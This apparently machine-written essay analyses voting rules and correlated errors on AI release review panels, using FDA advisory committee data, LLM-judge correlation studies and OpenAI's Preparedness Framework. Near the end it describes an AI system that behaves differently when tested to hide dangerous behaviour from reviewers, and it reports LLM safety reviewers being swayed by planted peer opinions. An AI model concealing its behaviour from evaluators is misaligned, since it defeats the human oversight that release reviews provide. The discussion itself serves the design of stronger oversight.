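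*Effects of two procedural factors on group decision-making*, a dissertation on mock civil juries, also found no significant difference in verdicts between majority and unanimity rules. The rules did affect how far members accepted the verdict afterwards and how much their own opinions had changed. Such differences could lead a group to persist with a failing decision, but they would not show up in a count of first verdicts.

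The chair's behaviour has had more consistent effects than the closeness of the group. Esser reviews eleven laboratory studies and finds little support for Janis's claim that cohesive groups are especially prone to groupthink. But in several of the studies, groups with directive leaders brought up fewer facts or fewer solutions. In one, by Carrie Leana, groups tended to go along with a leader who stated a preference early, although members expressed less agreement with it in private. A release panel could easily limit this effect by having the chair speak last. Holding members accountable for the decision also seems to help. In one experiment, accountability made agreement harder to reach and decisions less risky, but a follow-up found similar benefits only in groups of men.

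Esser's review also covers a real launch decision, that of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer scored 88 statements from the presidential commission's report as evidence for or against groupthink. Twice as many were for it as against it, and the balance shifted further towards groupthink in the 24 hours before launch. Case studies like this are weak evidence, because the analysts knew how the launch ended and the report was written to explain a disaster.

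### Giving the dissenter some help

One old remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group seems to favour. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, which is when a panel most needs it. The advocate also has to find the objection, and in the example of the three warnings, an advocate who had read only the common file would know none of them.

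In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could do this job. They put 96 people in Korea into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they controlled the junior's bonus. Role instructions steered the seniors towards a cautious option and the junior towards a bold one. Each group discussed two business decisions by text chat, one without AI and one with it.

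In half of the groups, a language model posted a counterargument, usually phrased as a question, after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. Lee and colleagues expected the channel to protect juniors, because nobody could tell whether a given objection came from a person.

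| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel made the experience worse for juniors, whom it was meant to help. Seniors said in interviews that they ignored the AI, and juniors then watched the group ignore their own arguments. Juniors with the channel wrote somewhat more, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The counterarguments without the channel improved the experience. Under either design, most groups still chose what the seniors wanted, as they did about 80% of the time overall.

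The experiment provides little evidence on whether better-supported dissent leads to better decisions, because neither task had a right answer. Only 12 juniors tried each design, and they were role-playing in a short chat with strangers. The juniors also argued for more risk, the opposite of what a dissenting safety reviewer would do. Seniors might listen more closely to a warning than to a call for more risk, or they might resent the warning more if a launch depended on it.

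The 80% matters more than the ratings for a panel's false approval rate. Support that makes objectors feel better without changing the verdict does not change D. It could even do harm if an organisation took the objector's satisfaction as a sign that the panel had dealt with the objection. Another disadvantage of the private channel was that it separated the objection from the person who could explain it. Colleagues had nobody to question about the evidence, so a junior with a demonstrable point would have had no good way to demonstrate it.

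## Voting in US drug advisory committees

Most people in the experiments so far were students, and little depended on what they decided. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a long public record of experts voting on products that can kill people. When the agency finds a new drug or medical device hard to judge, it can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss it in public and vote. The transcripts show how each member voted.

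Most committee members have a medical degree or a doctorate. Members include practising doctors, researchers and statisticians, and some represent patients or consumers. Some serve for years, while others join for one meeting because they know the disease or the type of product. According to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, the median committee had 15 members, and about half of all members were temporary.

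A meeting usually lasts a day. Members receive briefing documents from the manufacturer and the FDA, hear both present, ask questions and discuss the case. They then vote yes or no, or abstain, on questions the FDA wrote, typically about whether the product works, whether it is safe and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

The committee only advises, so it has no approval threshold. People treat the majority vote as its recommendation, but the FDA makes the decision and does not have to follow the advice.

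### How often the FDA departs from the advice

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA then did. The agency's action matched the vote 88% of the time. For new drugs, the rate of agreement depended on the length of the wait.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA's action matched after one year | FDA's action matched by November 2022 |
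|---|---|---|
| For approval | 85% | 97% |
| Against approval | 88% | 67% |

The FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against. Not all of these approvals overruled the experts. The median delay between a negative vote and approval was almost two years, and manufacturers may have produced new evidence in that time. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to look at it. Daval and colleagues found only eight repeat votes, six of which reversed an earlier rejection, and the FDA approved all eight drugs.

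The best-known case of the FDA departing from a committee's advice is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug it approved in 2021 after the committee had voted almost unanimously against it. Three advisers resigned in protest, and the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug by early 2024, according to Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*.

Calculations of an advisory panel's error rates should include departures like these. Suppose the five-member release panel decides by majority, with a p_D of 0.25 and a p_S of 0.8, and the organisation departs from its advice as often as the FDA did within a year. If those departures are unrelated to whether a system is dangerous, false approvals rise from 10.4% to 19.7%, and the share of safe systems approved falls from 94% to 81%. An organisation that overrules its panel only when it has better evidence could reduce both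 kinds of error. The rate of agreement alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

### From voting in turn to voting simultaneously

Until 2007, members usually voted aloud in turn, each giving their reasons before the next person spoke. In 1999 a committee considered the painkiller Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks. When the chair asked one member to begin, the member replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

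Since 1 August 2007, members have voted simultaneously, normally by pressing a button. Each member states and explains their vote only after the votes are final. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives the main reason as the risk of "momentum", in which early votes influence later ones, perhaps without the later voters noticing. A remark during the vote could also change how members interpret the question. The FDA rejected secret ballots because the public should know which expert holds which opinion.

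Unanimous votes became much less common after committees switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions about new drugs between 1996 and 2014. The vote was unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously.

### Separating copying from shared evidence

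Members who vote in turn may agree because the evidence is clear, and the drugs that came up before 2007 may have been easier to judge. To separate these explanations from copying, Newham and Midjord built a statistical model in which a vote depends on four things:

- how promising the drug looks to everyone at the start;
- the member's own reading of the evidence;
- how sure the member needs to be before voting yes;
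- whether the member takes earlier votes into account.

The first three matter under both procedures, so the simultaneous votes, which involve no copying, help to estimate them. The fourth can matter only when members vote in turn, and the order of the votes helps to identify it. The yes and no votes should be scattered around the table if a committee splits evenly because the evidence is mixed, but they should tend to come in runs if members copy one another. This assumes that like-minded people do not sit together, and the seating order was unrelated to members' education or to whether they were regular members.

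The model suggests that about half of members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of the votes cast in turn were "herd votes", which the member would have cast the other way if they had ignored the earlier ones. The share of herd votes is much smaller because earlier votes often agree with a member's own view or are too weak to change it. Even so, in simulations where a drug starts with an even chance of deserving approval, voting in turn raises the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%.

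Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to consider earlier votes (55% against 38%). A release panel that invites a specialist for one case should therefore take particular care to get that person's judgement before the others state theirs.

The 9% estimate comes from a model in which earlier votes are the only thing later voters learn from. But members gave their reasons as they voted, so some apparent copying may have been a response to a good argument. The model also estimates that a member's own reading of the evidence points the wrong way 20% of the time. That estimate is based on how often members disagreed, not on whether the drugs turned out well, so agreement on a shared mistake can count as evidence of accuracy.

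An earlier study, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, examined a committee on heart devices between 1997 and 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. This is not what we would expect if members copied earlier speakers. But the study covered only non-unanimous votes, so it excluded every case in which the whole committee followed the first speakers.

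Davis and his colleagues had already studied polling order in the laboratory, where they could assign it. In *Effects of Straw Polls on Group Decision Making* (1988), they used six-person mock juries that began evenly split. When the three jurors on one side announced their views first, they formed a "local majority", and the next juror, who had privately favoured the other side, sometimes joined them. *Some Social Mechanics of Group Decision Making* (1989) varied the initial split as well as the polling order. Researchers in such experiments know each juror's opinion before the poll, so they can observe changes directly, whereas Newham and Midjord had to infer them. However, mock jurors have less expertise than FDA advisers, so the size of the effect may differ on FDA committees.

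### How five votes can carry the information of two

Suppose the five members of the release panel vote in turn. If the first two both approve, a later member who would have objected may copy them. If they do not both approve, everyone follows their own judgement.

| How often later objectors copy two early approvals | Majority: dangerous approved | Majority: safe approved | Unanimity: dangerous approved | Unanimity: safe approved |
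|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.4% | 94.2% | 0.1% | 32.8% |
| Half the time | 12.7% | 94.7% | 1.5% | 46.7% |
| Always | 13.0% | 94.7% | 6.3% | 64.0% |

Copying has little effect under majority rule, because a panel with two early approvals needs only one more. Under unanimity, copying removes most of the protection. If the last three members always copy, the panel makes errors as often as a panel of two (0.25² is 6.3%, and 0.8² is 64%). It approves 64 times as many dangerous systems as five independent members would.

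Members might copy objections as well as approvals. If the fourth and fifth voters always join whichever side is ahead after three votes, a majority panel of five performs like a majority panel of three, and its false approval rate rises from 10.4% to 15.6%.

A 5–0 vote looks the same in the minutes whether or not some members copied others' votes. Each independent approval multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 3.2 (0.8 ÷ 0.25), so five multiply them by about 336, while two independent approvals and three copied ones multiply them by only about 10. If one system in ten is dangerous, the chance that a unanimously approved system is dangerous is about 1 in 3,000 when all five votes are independent and 1 in 93 when three are copied.

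The FDA appears to give more weight to unanimous advice. Chan and Markou report in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* that the agency follows 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of majority ones. Part of that gap must be because unanimous cases are clearer. But when members voted in turn, some unanimous votes were probably weaker evidence than they seemed.

### Whether the new procedure improved decisions

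Chan and Markou explain the fall in unanimous votes differently. Members who expect to hear others vote before their own turn can be passive in the discussion, while members who must all vote at once have to ask what the others think. If they are right, simultaneous voting changes what members know when they vote, as well as preventing them from copying each other.

To test this, they analysed transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, using software that measures how widely the words in a discussion range in meaning. Discussions were broader after the change. Members also divided speaking time more equally, and the share of questions addressed to another voting member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. They estimate that the broader discussions account for just over half of the fall in unanimity.

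However, every committee changed at the same time, so there was no control group. The FDA's guidance also told chairs to encourage a robust discussion and ask every member for their views before the vote. Some of the improvement in the discussions may have come from chairs following that instruction, not from the incentive that Chan and Markou describe. A release panel could adopt both measures without knowing which one works.

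They also checked what happened to 215 drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved.

| Outcome after approval | Members voted in turn | Members voted simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug approved without the FDA's most serious warning later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter. But eleven withdrawals are too few to establish a difference, and the newer drugs had been on the market for less time. When Chan and Markou adjusted for time on the market, the fall in new warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not. Other rules changed in the same period, including tighter limits on conflicts of interest.

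These percentages give the share of approved drugs that turned out badly, whereas the release panel's false approval rate is the share of dangerous systems that it approves. The two measures can differ greatly. If one system in ten is dangerous, the five-member majority panel approves 10.4% of dangerous systems, but only 1.2% of the systems it approves are dangerous. The FDA's records also cannot show how often committees wrongly rejected drugs.

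Canen and Iaryczower's study of FDA committees, *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), estimates that deliberation makes decisions significantly more accurate, but that changing the deliberation rules or the membership does not uniformly improve outcomes.

### Committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA had been using its committees less even before 2025. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In 2025 the agency also held "expert panels", at which individual experts could offer recommendations. MedPage Today, which got much of its account from Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, reported that the FDA announced a panel on menopause only days in advance and that supporters of the panellists filled the room. The center's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* argues that researchers on these panels may want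 to please officials who could influence their future funding. It also criticises the older committees, saying that some members seem not to have read most of the briefing material and that the FDA sometimes appears to have chosen members to get the answer it wanted.

Advisory committees continued to hold formal votes in 2026. In June, a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had earlier declined to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, another committee supported a melanoma drug that the FDA had rejected twice, although the agency's scientists still had concerns (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

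A week before the melanoma vote, a committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, described the result as a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and noted the lack of substantive evidence that the peptides were safe or effective. Simultaneous voting does not determine how much evidence members should require or who appoints them. Three votes are also too few to show how often the FDA now departs from its committees' advice, and the counts of such departures end in 2022.

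### Drug committees and AI panels

Like an FDA committee, an AI release panel is made up of specialists who each understand part of the file and depend on one another for the rest, which makes it tempting to copy each other's votes. At some companies, including OpenAI, internal reviewers advise without having the final say, as FDA committees do.

Drug advisory committees and AI release panels both have to deal with conflicts of interest. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that drug committee members with financial ties to drug companies were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader definition. Expertise predicted votes better than financial ties did. These findings offer limited reassurance about a panel of the developer's own employees, whose salaries and promotion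 depend on the company whose product they are judging.

FDA committees and AI release panels differ more in the evidence they review than in their members. An FDA committee usually has controlled trials, which compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. A release panel has test results from a system that may behave differently once people use it, and it rarely has a comparison group for the harm it is trying to prevent.

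Even controlled trials can miss harm that takes years to appear. When a committee reviewed the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device, some members warned that a two-year trial was too short. Serious complications often appeared only after about ten years. Drugs stay on the market long enough for researchers to count such failures and compare voting procedures, yet Chan and Markou found only eleven withdrawals. AI companies often replace a model within months, so a release panel may never learn how its approvals would have turned out over a decade.

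## Shared errors: 28 AI models judging the same cases

Simultaneous voting stops panel members from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same flawed evidence. Suppose the five-member panel again has a p_D of 0.25, but on 30% of dangerous systems all five members share one judgement. On those systems they either all approve, with probability 0.25, or all object. On the rest they judge independently. Under unanimity, the false approval rate is now

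0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25⁵ = 0.0757

False approvals rise from 0.1% to 7.6% under unanimity and from 10.4% to 14.7% under majority rule, even though no member has become less reliable. As in the earlier example of easy and hard systems, the rate rises proportionately more under unanimity.

### A model of partly shared judgement

Most reviewers are probably somewhere between complete independence and a single shared judgement. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, published in July 2026, Haifeng Li and Mo Hai model the cases in between. Each member forms a score for each system, and a low score leads to approval. Member i's score is

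√ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε_i

W is a random number that all members share, which could represent how alarming the file looks to everyone, and ε_i is a random number for member i alone. Both follow the standard normal distribution. The member approves if the score is no higher than Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Each member therefore approves with probability p whatever the value of ρ, the correlation between any two members' scores.

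A panel that needs k approvals releases the system when the k-th lowest score is no higher than this cutoff. W moves every score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so the probability of approval is

Pr(√ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε_(k) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p))

where ε_(k) is the k-th lowest of the members' own numbers. Changing the threshold or adding members affects only the second term. The first is the same for every panel that shares W.

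The formula gives the following results for the five-member panel when p_D is 0.25, p_S is 0.8, and ρ is 0.6 for both kinds of system.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous approved, ρ = 0 | Dangerous approved, ρ = 0.6 | Safe approved, ρ = 0 | Safe approved, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10.4% | 21.2% | 94.2% | 84.0% |
| Four | 1.6% | 12.3% | 73.7% | 73.3% |
| All five | 0.1% | 5.4% | 32.8% | 55.0% |

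A majority of five is now only slightly better than a single reviewer, who would approve 25% of dangerous systems. As ρ approaches 1, every threshold gives the same result as a single reviewer.

The best threshold also changes. With independent members, four of five was the best rule for any cost ratio κ between 2.3 and 28. With a ρ of 0.6, it is best only between about 1.2 and 2.7. Unanimity is best between about 2.7 and 10, and above that, blocking every system without asking the panel is better. An organisation with a κ of 10 that assumed independence would choose four of five and incur a loss of 1.50, compared with 1 for blocking everything.

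Nor can it solve the problem by appointing more reviewers. As a majority panel grows, the members' own errors cancel out but W remains. If each member is right with probability p, and p is above one half, the panel's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For members who are right 80% of the time and a ρ of 0.6, this limit is about 14%, compared with 20% for one member. Condorcet's theorem, which assumes a ρ of 0, puts it at zero. An endless majority of the reviewers in the table would still approve 19.2% of dangerous systems, so replacing five of them with an unlimited number would prevent only 2 false approvals per hundred.

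### When unanimous approval is weak evidence

When ρ is 0.6 for both kinds of system, five approvals multiply the odds of safety by about 10, compared with 336 when members are independent. Each further approval still raises those odds.

That can change if members' errors cluster more on dangerous systems than on safe ones. Li and Hai give an example of a nine-member committee for which a 9–0 vote is weaker evidence of quality than an 8–1 vote. The 30% example at the start of this section works the same way if members always judge safe systems independently:

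| Vote | Probability if safe | Probability if dangerous | Odds of safety multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 for approval | 32.8% | 7.6% | 4.3 |
| 4–1 for approval | 41.0% | 1.0% | 40 |

If 1 in 10 systems is dangerous, about 1 in 40 of those approved unanimously will be dangerous, compared with 1 in 360 of those approved 4–1. The lone objection is reassuring because it shows that the members did not all share one judgement.

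A charter should not respond by requiring an objection, because members would soon learn to supply a token one, which would not be evidence that they had judged independently. It would make more sense, after a quick 5–0 vote, to ask each member what they relied on.

People don't seem to reason well about this kind of evidence. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), Sebastian Fehrler, Anna Hochleitner and Moritz Janas had people choose between two options, alone or in groups of three, using signals whose correlation depended on which option was right, so too many signals pointing the same way could be misleading. Individuals and groups did about equally poorly. As game theory had predicted, members of groups with conflicting preferences were more honest with one another when signals were correlated in this way than when they were independent.

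### What the 28 models did

Li and Hai then measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. They gave 28 language models 1,557 items to approve or reject, in four tasks:

- checking claims against evidence;
- checking solutions to mathematics problems, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error;
- reviewing short programs, some of which the researchers had altered so that they failed a test;
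- telling true answers from common misconceptions.

Each model judged each item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes. Twenty of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other eight were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

When the same model judged an item repeatedly, its errors were almost identical (the median ρ was 1.00), and a majority of three such votes was barely better than one. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different ones, so using models from different families may not help an organisation avoid shared errors.

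Asking the open-weight models to reason step by step before voting reduced their estimated correlation on bad items in all four tasks, although the reduction in mathematics could be due to chance. The commercial models showed no clear reduction. Their correlations on bad items were already high, at 0.90 for checking claims and 0.78 for spotting misconceptions, but only a few pairs provided usable estimates.

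Larger committees helped less than they would have if the models' errors were independent. When committees grew from 3 models to 25, average loss fell from 0.25 to 0.19 for checking claims and by similar amounts for code review and misconceptions, but rose slightly for mathematics.

To test the model, Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from the odd-numbered items and used them to predict committees' performance on the even-numbered ones. Predictions based on the measured correlations accounted for 96.7% of the variation in loss, compared with 84.0% for predictions that treated errors as independent. They also used both sets of predictions to choose thresholds for values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

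| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| From the costs, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From the costs and the measured correlations | 50.77 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from taking the harm of each error into account, and only one-fifth from measuring correlations. This is encouraging for a release panel that knows roughly how harmful each error would be but cannot measure ρ. However, a panel deciding on dangerous systems would probably have a κ well above 4, and ignoring correlation then increases the loss more. In the five-member example with a ρ of 0.6, using a four-of-five rule instead of unanimity adds 0.09 to the loss at a κ of 4 and 0.51 at a κ of 10.

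The measurements are also less precise than one would expect from the number of votes. About three-quarters of the estimated correlation tables were mathematically inconsistent, and the researchers had to adjust them before making predictions. The held-out items came from the same four tasks, so the test does not show that correlations measured on one kind of case would predict performance on another.

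### How many votes a panel is worth

Other studies have found similar correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The analysis converts the average correlation r between members' errors into a number of effective votes:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With an r of 0.39, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member. A panel of independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

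This r is lower than the ρ of 0.6 in Li and Hai's model partly because it measures correlation between votes, not between the scores behind them. In the five-member panel, a ρ of 0.6 on dangerous systems produces a correlation of about 0.38 between votes, which makes the five reviewers equivalent to about two effective votes.

Kohli also reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on the same kinds of items, so people's errors overlapped less than the models' did. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, and many items were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with the key may have had a reasonable interpretation.

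The same pattern appears when models estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between different models' errors, or about 0.65 with methods that give extreme values less weight. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models from different companies forecasting 568 events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures suggest that errors would be less correlated on a panel of people than on a panel of models, but forecasters can each look for their own evidence, while members of a release panel usually read the same file.

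### A misleading message to every reviewer

Shared information can make each member less accurate, as well as making their errors coincide. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) studied six language models that reviewed content for safety. The researchers wrote the opinions attributed to the models' peers. The experiment did not test how people respond to colleagues.

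Each model judged an item alone and then again after seeing six peer opinions. When the peers wrongly called harmless content unsafe, the average reviewer's false alarm rate was 87.5%, compared with 56.5% when the peers abstained. A majority vote raised the rate to 100% when the peers were wrong, but lowered it to 43% when they abstained. On a release panel, a false alarm corresponds to a false rejection, and missing harmful content corresponds to a false approval. The panel's rate of missing harmful content rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

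The models followed peers towards "unsafe" 75% of the time, but towards "safe" only 17% of the time. They were less reliably cautious when a supposed senior authority called harmful content safe. Four of the six models then changed some of their correct verdicts, and one did so almost every time.

Hu and Qu could predict the panel's 100% false alarm rate from the individual rates, without assuming any further correlation. The message had made the reviewers so likely to be wrong that majority voting amplified their errors. When the models judged alone, their panel raised false alarms on 21.6% of harmless items, compared with the 8.6% expected from independent reviewers with the same individual rates. These errors overlapped because the same items were difficult for different models.

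### People advised by several AI models

A human panel may use AI models as advisers even if the models have no vote. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to several AI advisers at once. The 348 participants, recruited online in Japan, each made 50 predictions about one of three topics: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. For each prediction, they gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and a language model wrote their explanations.

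Three advisers were better than one for predicting income (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and dating choices (a median of 68% against 64%), but not significantly better for predicting reoffending. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one on any task. The next table shows how often participants who initially disagreed with most of the five advisers switched to the majority's answer.

| Advisers' opinions | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
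|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because these advisers were more accurate when they agreed. But it also led people to abandon correct answers. When all three advisers agreed on a wrong answer, participants who had been right at first kept their answer only 21% of the time for income, 42% for reoffending and 32% for dating. When only two of the three agreed on the wrong answer, participants kept theirs 60%, 75% and 65% of the time.

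A member of a release panel could make the same mistake after consulting several AI models about a file. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a user cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether a unanimous panel of AIs is right, and that correlated errors make such a panel wrong more often. A member who checks a doubt against several AIs may therefore drop it on weak evidence.

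One way to limit this influence is to have people judge before they see any AI verdict. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested this with 10 existing datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements about fake videos. In their procedure, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's verdict breaks any tie. In all 10 datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points.

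The second person, who broke ties without seeing the AI's verdict, sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right but rejected its verdict only 47% of the time when it was wrong. This suggests that people and AI models tend to find the same cases difficult. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people advice, because people who had already reached the right answer usually kept it despite the advice. The procedure might therefore be a poor choice for a release panel, even with better average accuracy, if the AI's errors are concentrated on dangerous systems.

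### What could make human reviewers wrong together

The most obvious source of shared error on a human panel is the evaluation report. If the developer did not test for a danger, or described a worrying result as routine, every member starts with the same flawed evidence. Members who work for the developer may also have learned to dismiss the same risks.

An AI-written summary could have a similar effect. If it leaves out a warning that is in the full file, all five members may miss it. Having a different model summarise the file for each member would probably help less than one might expect, because models' errors overlap so much.

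It is unclear how often people adopt AI models' errors. Spiro tested for this using 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than would be expected if both were moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The crowd was also much more accurate than the models. Reviewers who need an AI summary to get through a long file may rely on AI more than these forecasters did.

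A system that behaves differently when tested is harder to deal with, because even an accurate report could mislead all five careful reviewers. Such behaviour would also make errors cluster on dangerous systems, since a safe system has no dangerous behaviour to hide. Unanimous approval can then be weaker evidence of safety than a split vote.

A reviewer with a separate source of evidence can reduce some of these errors, depending on the voting rule. In the 30% example, suppose one of the five members always judges independently while the other four still share a judgement. False approvals then fall from 7.6% to 1.9% under unanimity but stay at 14.7% under majority rule, because the four can outvote the fifth. The independent reviewer could run their own tests or read the original logs before reading the summary. But if the system conceals its behaviour in every test, they will need other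 evidence, such as records of how it behaved in actual use.

No published study appears to have measured how much the errors of human release reviewers overlap. Such a study would need each reviewer's private verdict from before the discussion and a later finding on whether the system was dangerous. It would also have to estimate the correlation between reviewers' errors separately for dangerous and safe systems. Even with 25 dangerous systems, the estimate for one pair of reviewers would have a standard error of about 0.2, too large to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero.

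An organisation could get some of this information sooner by giving reviewers practice files with known faults, much as Li and Hai planted errors in mathematics problems. It could also compare its members' rate of disagreement with the rate expected from independent members, as Sasahara and colleagues suggest. Five independent reviewers with the usual p_D and p_S would all vote the same way on 24% of dangerous systems and 33% of safe ones. With a ρ of 0.6, the figures would be 53% and 59%. Easy cases also produce unanimous votes, so the organisation would first need to allow for each case's difficulty.

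## OpenAI's release reviews

OpenAI's reviewers only give advice, whereas the panels discussed so far could usually stop a release by voting to block it. An executive decides whether to release a system, and the board can reverse that decision. Unlike the FDA, OpenAI sells the products its reviewers judge.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure. It applies to systems that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research itself. For each of these dangers it defines two levels of capability. A system at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. An appendix describes who decides:

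1. Staff test the system and report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. If the system reaches either level, they also report on its safeguards.
2. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend changes. Its chair makes any final decision the group needs.
3. The CEO, or someone the CEO names, decides whether to release the system and can accept any remaining risk. The CEO can also decide without the group.
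4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse it.

The CEO or the CEO's delegate also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve for a year at a time. The appendix doesn't specify a voting rule, a quorum or the number of members. The group may not vote at all, since the chair can settle any question.

This version was still current in early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who monitor OpenAI's restructuring. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had said in August that it was rewriting the framework. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish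 subsidiary a role in overseeing risk in the EU, but it refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of how the company decides on releases.

### Advice, decision and reversal in numbers

The procedure is a chain, and its false approval rate depends on every link. If *a* is the probability that the group recommends release, *o* the share of the group's objections that the CEO overrides, and *r* the share of releases that the board reverses, then

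probability of release = (a + o × (1 − a)) × (1 − r)

Suppose the group behaves like the five-member majority panel with a p_D of 0.25, so that it recommends releasing 10.4% of dangerous systems. The CEO follows every recommendation to release and overrides 20% of objections, and the board reverses half of the dangerous releases. (These rates are only illustrative, since OpenAI has not published any.) For a dangerous system, the formula gives

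(0.104 + 0.2 × 0.896) × 0.5 = 0.283 × 0.5 = 0.14

The CEO would release 28% of dangerous systems, and 14% would remain in use after the board's review.

Without the board, this chain would release a larger share of dangerous systems than a single reviewer, who would release 25%. The group does better than a single reviewer only if the CEO overrides less than about 16% of its objections. The overrides raise the share of safe systems released only from 94.2% to 95.4%, because the group rarely objects to safe systems.

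A CEO who can tell correct objections from mistaken ones would do better, but would have to do so very reliably. The group objects to 90% of dangerous systems and 6% of safe ones, about 15 times as often. At a κ of 1, overrides reduce the loss only if the CEO overrides mistaken objections more than 15 times as often as correct ones. At a κ of 10, the ratio would have to be 155. That might be possible if, for example, engineers had fixed the fault after the group met and the CEO had seen the new test results. It is much less likely if the CEO has read the same report as the group and weighs the risk differently.

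Because the CEO can override an objection, either the group or the CEO can approve a system, an arrangement Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy. The board's power to reverse a release adds a hierarchy, since both the CEO and the board must accept the system. If the board reversed half of all releases regardless of danger, only 48% of safe systems would stay in use.

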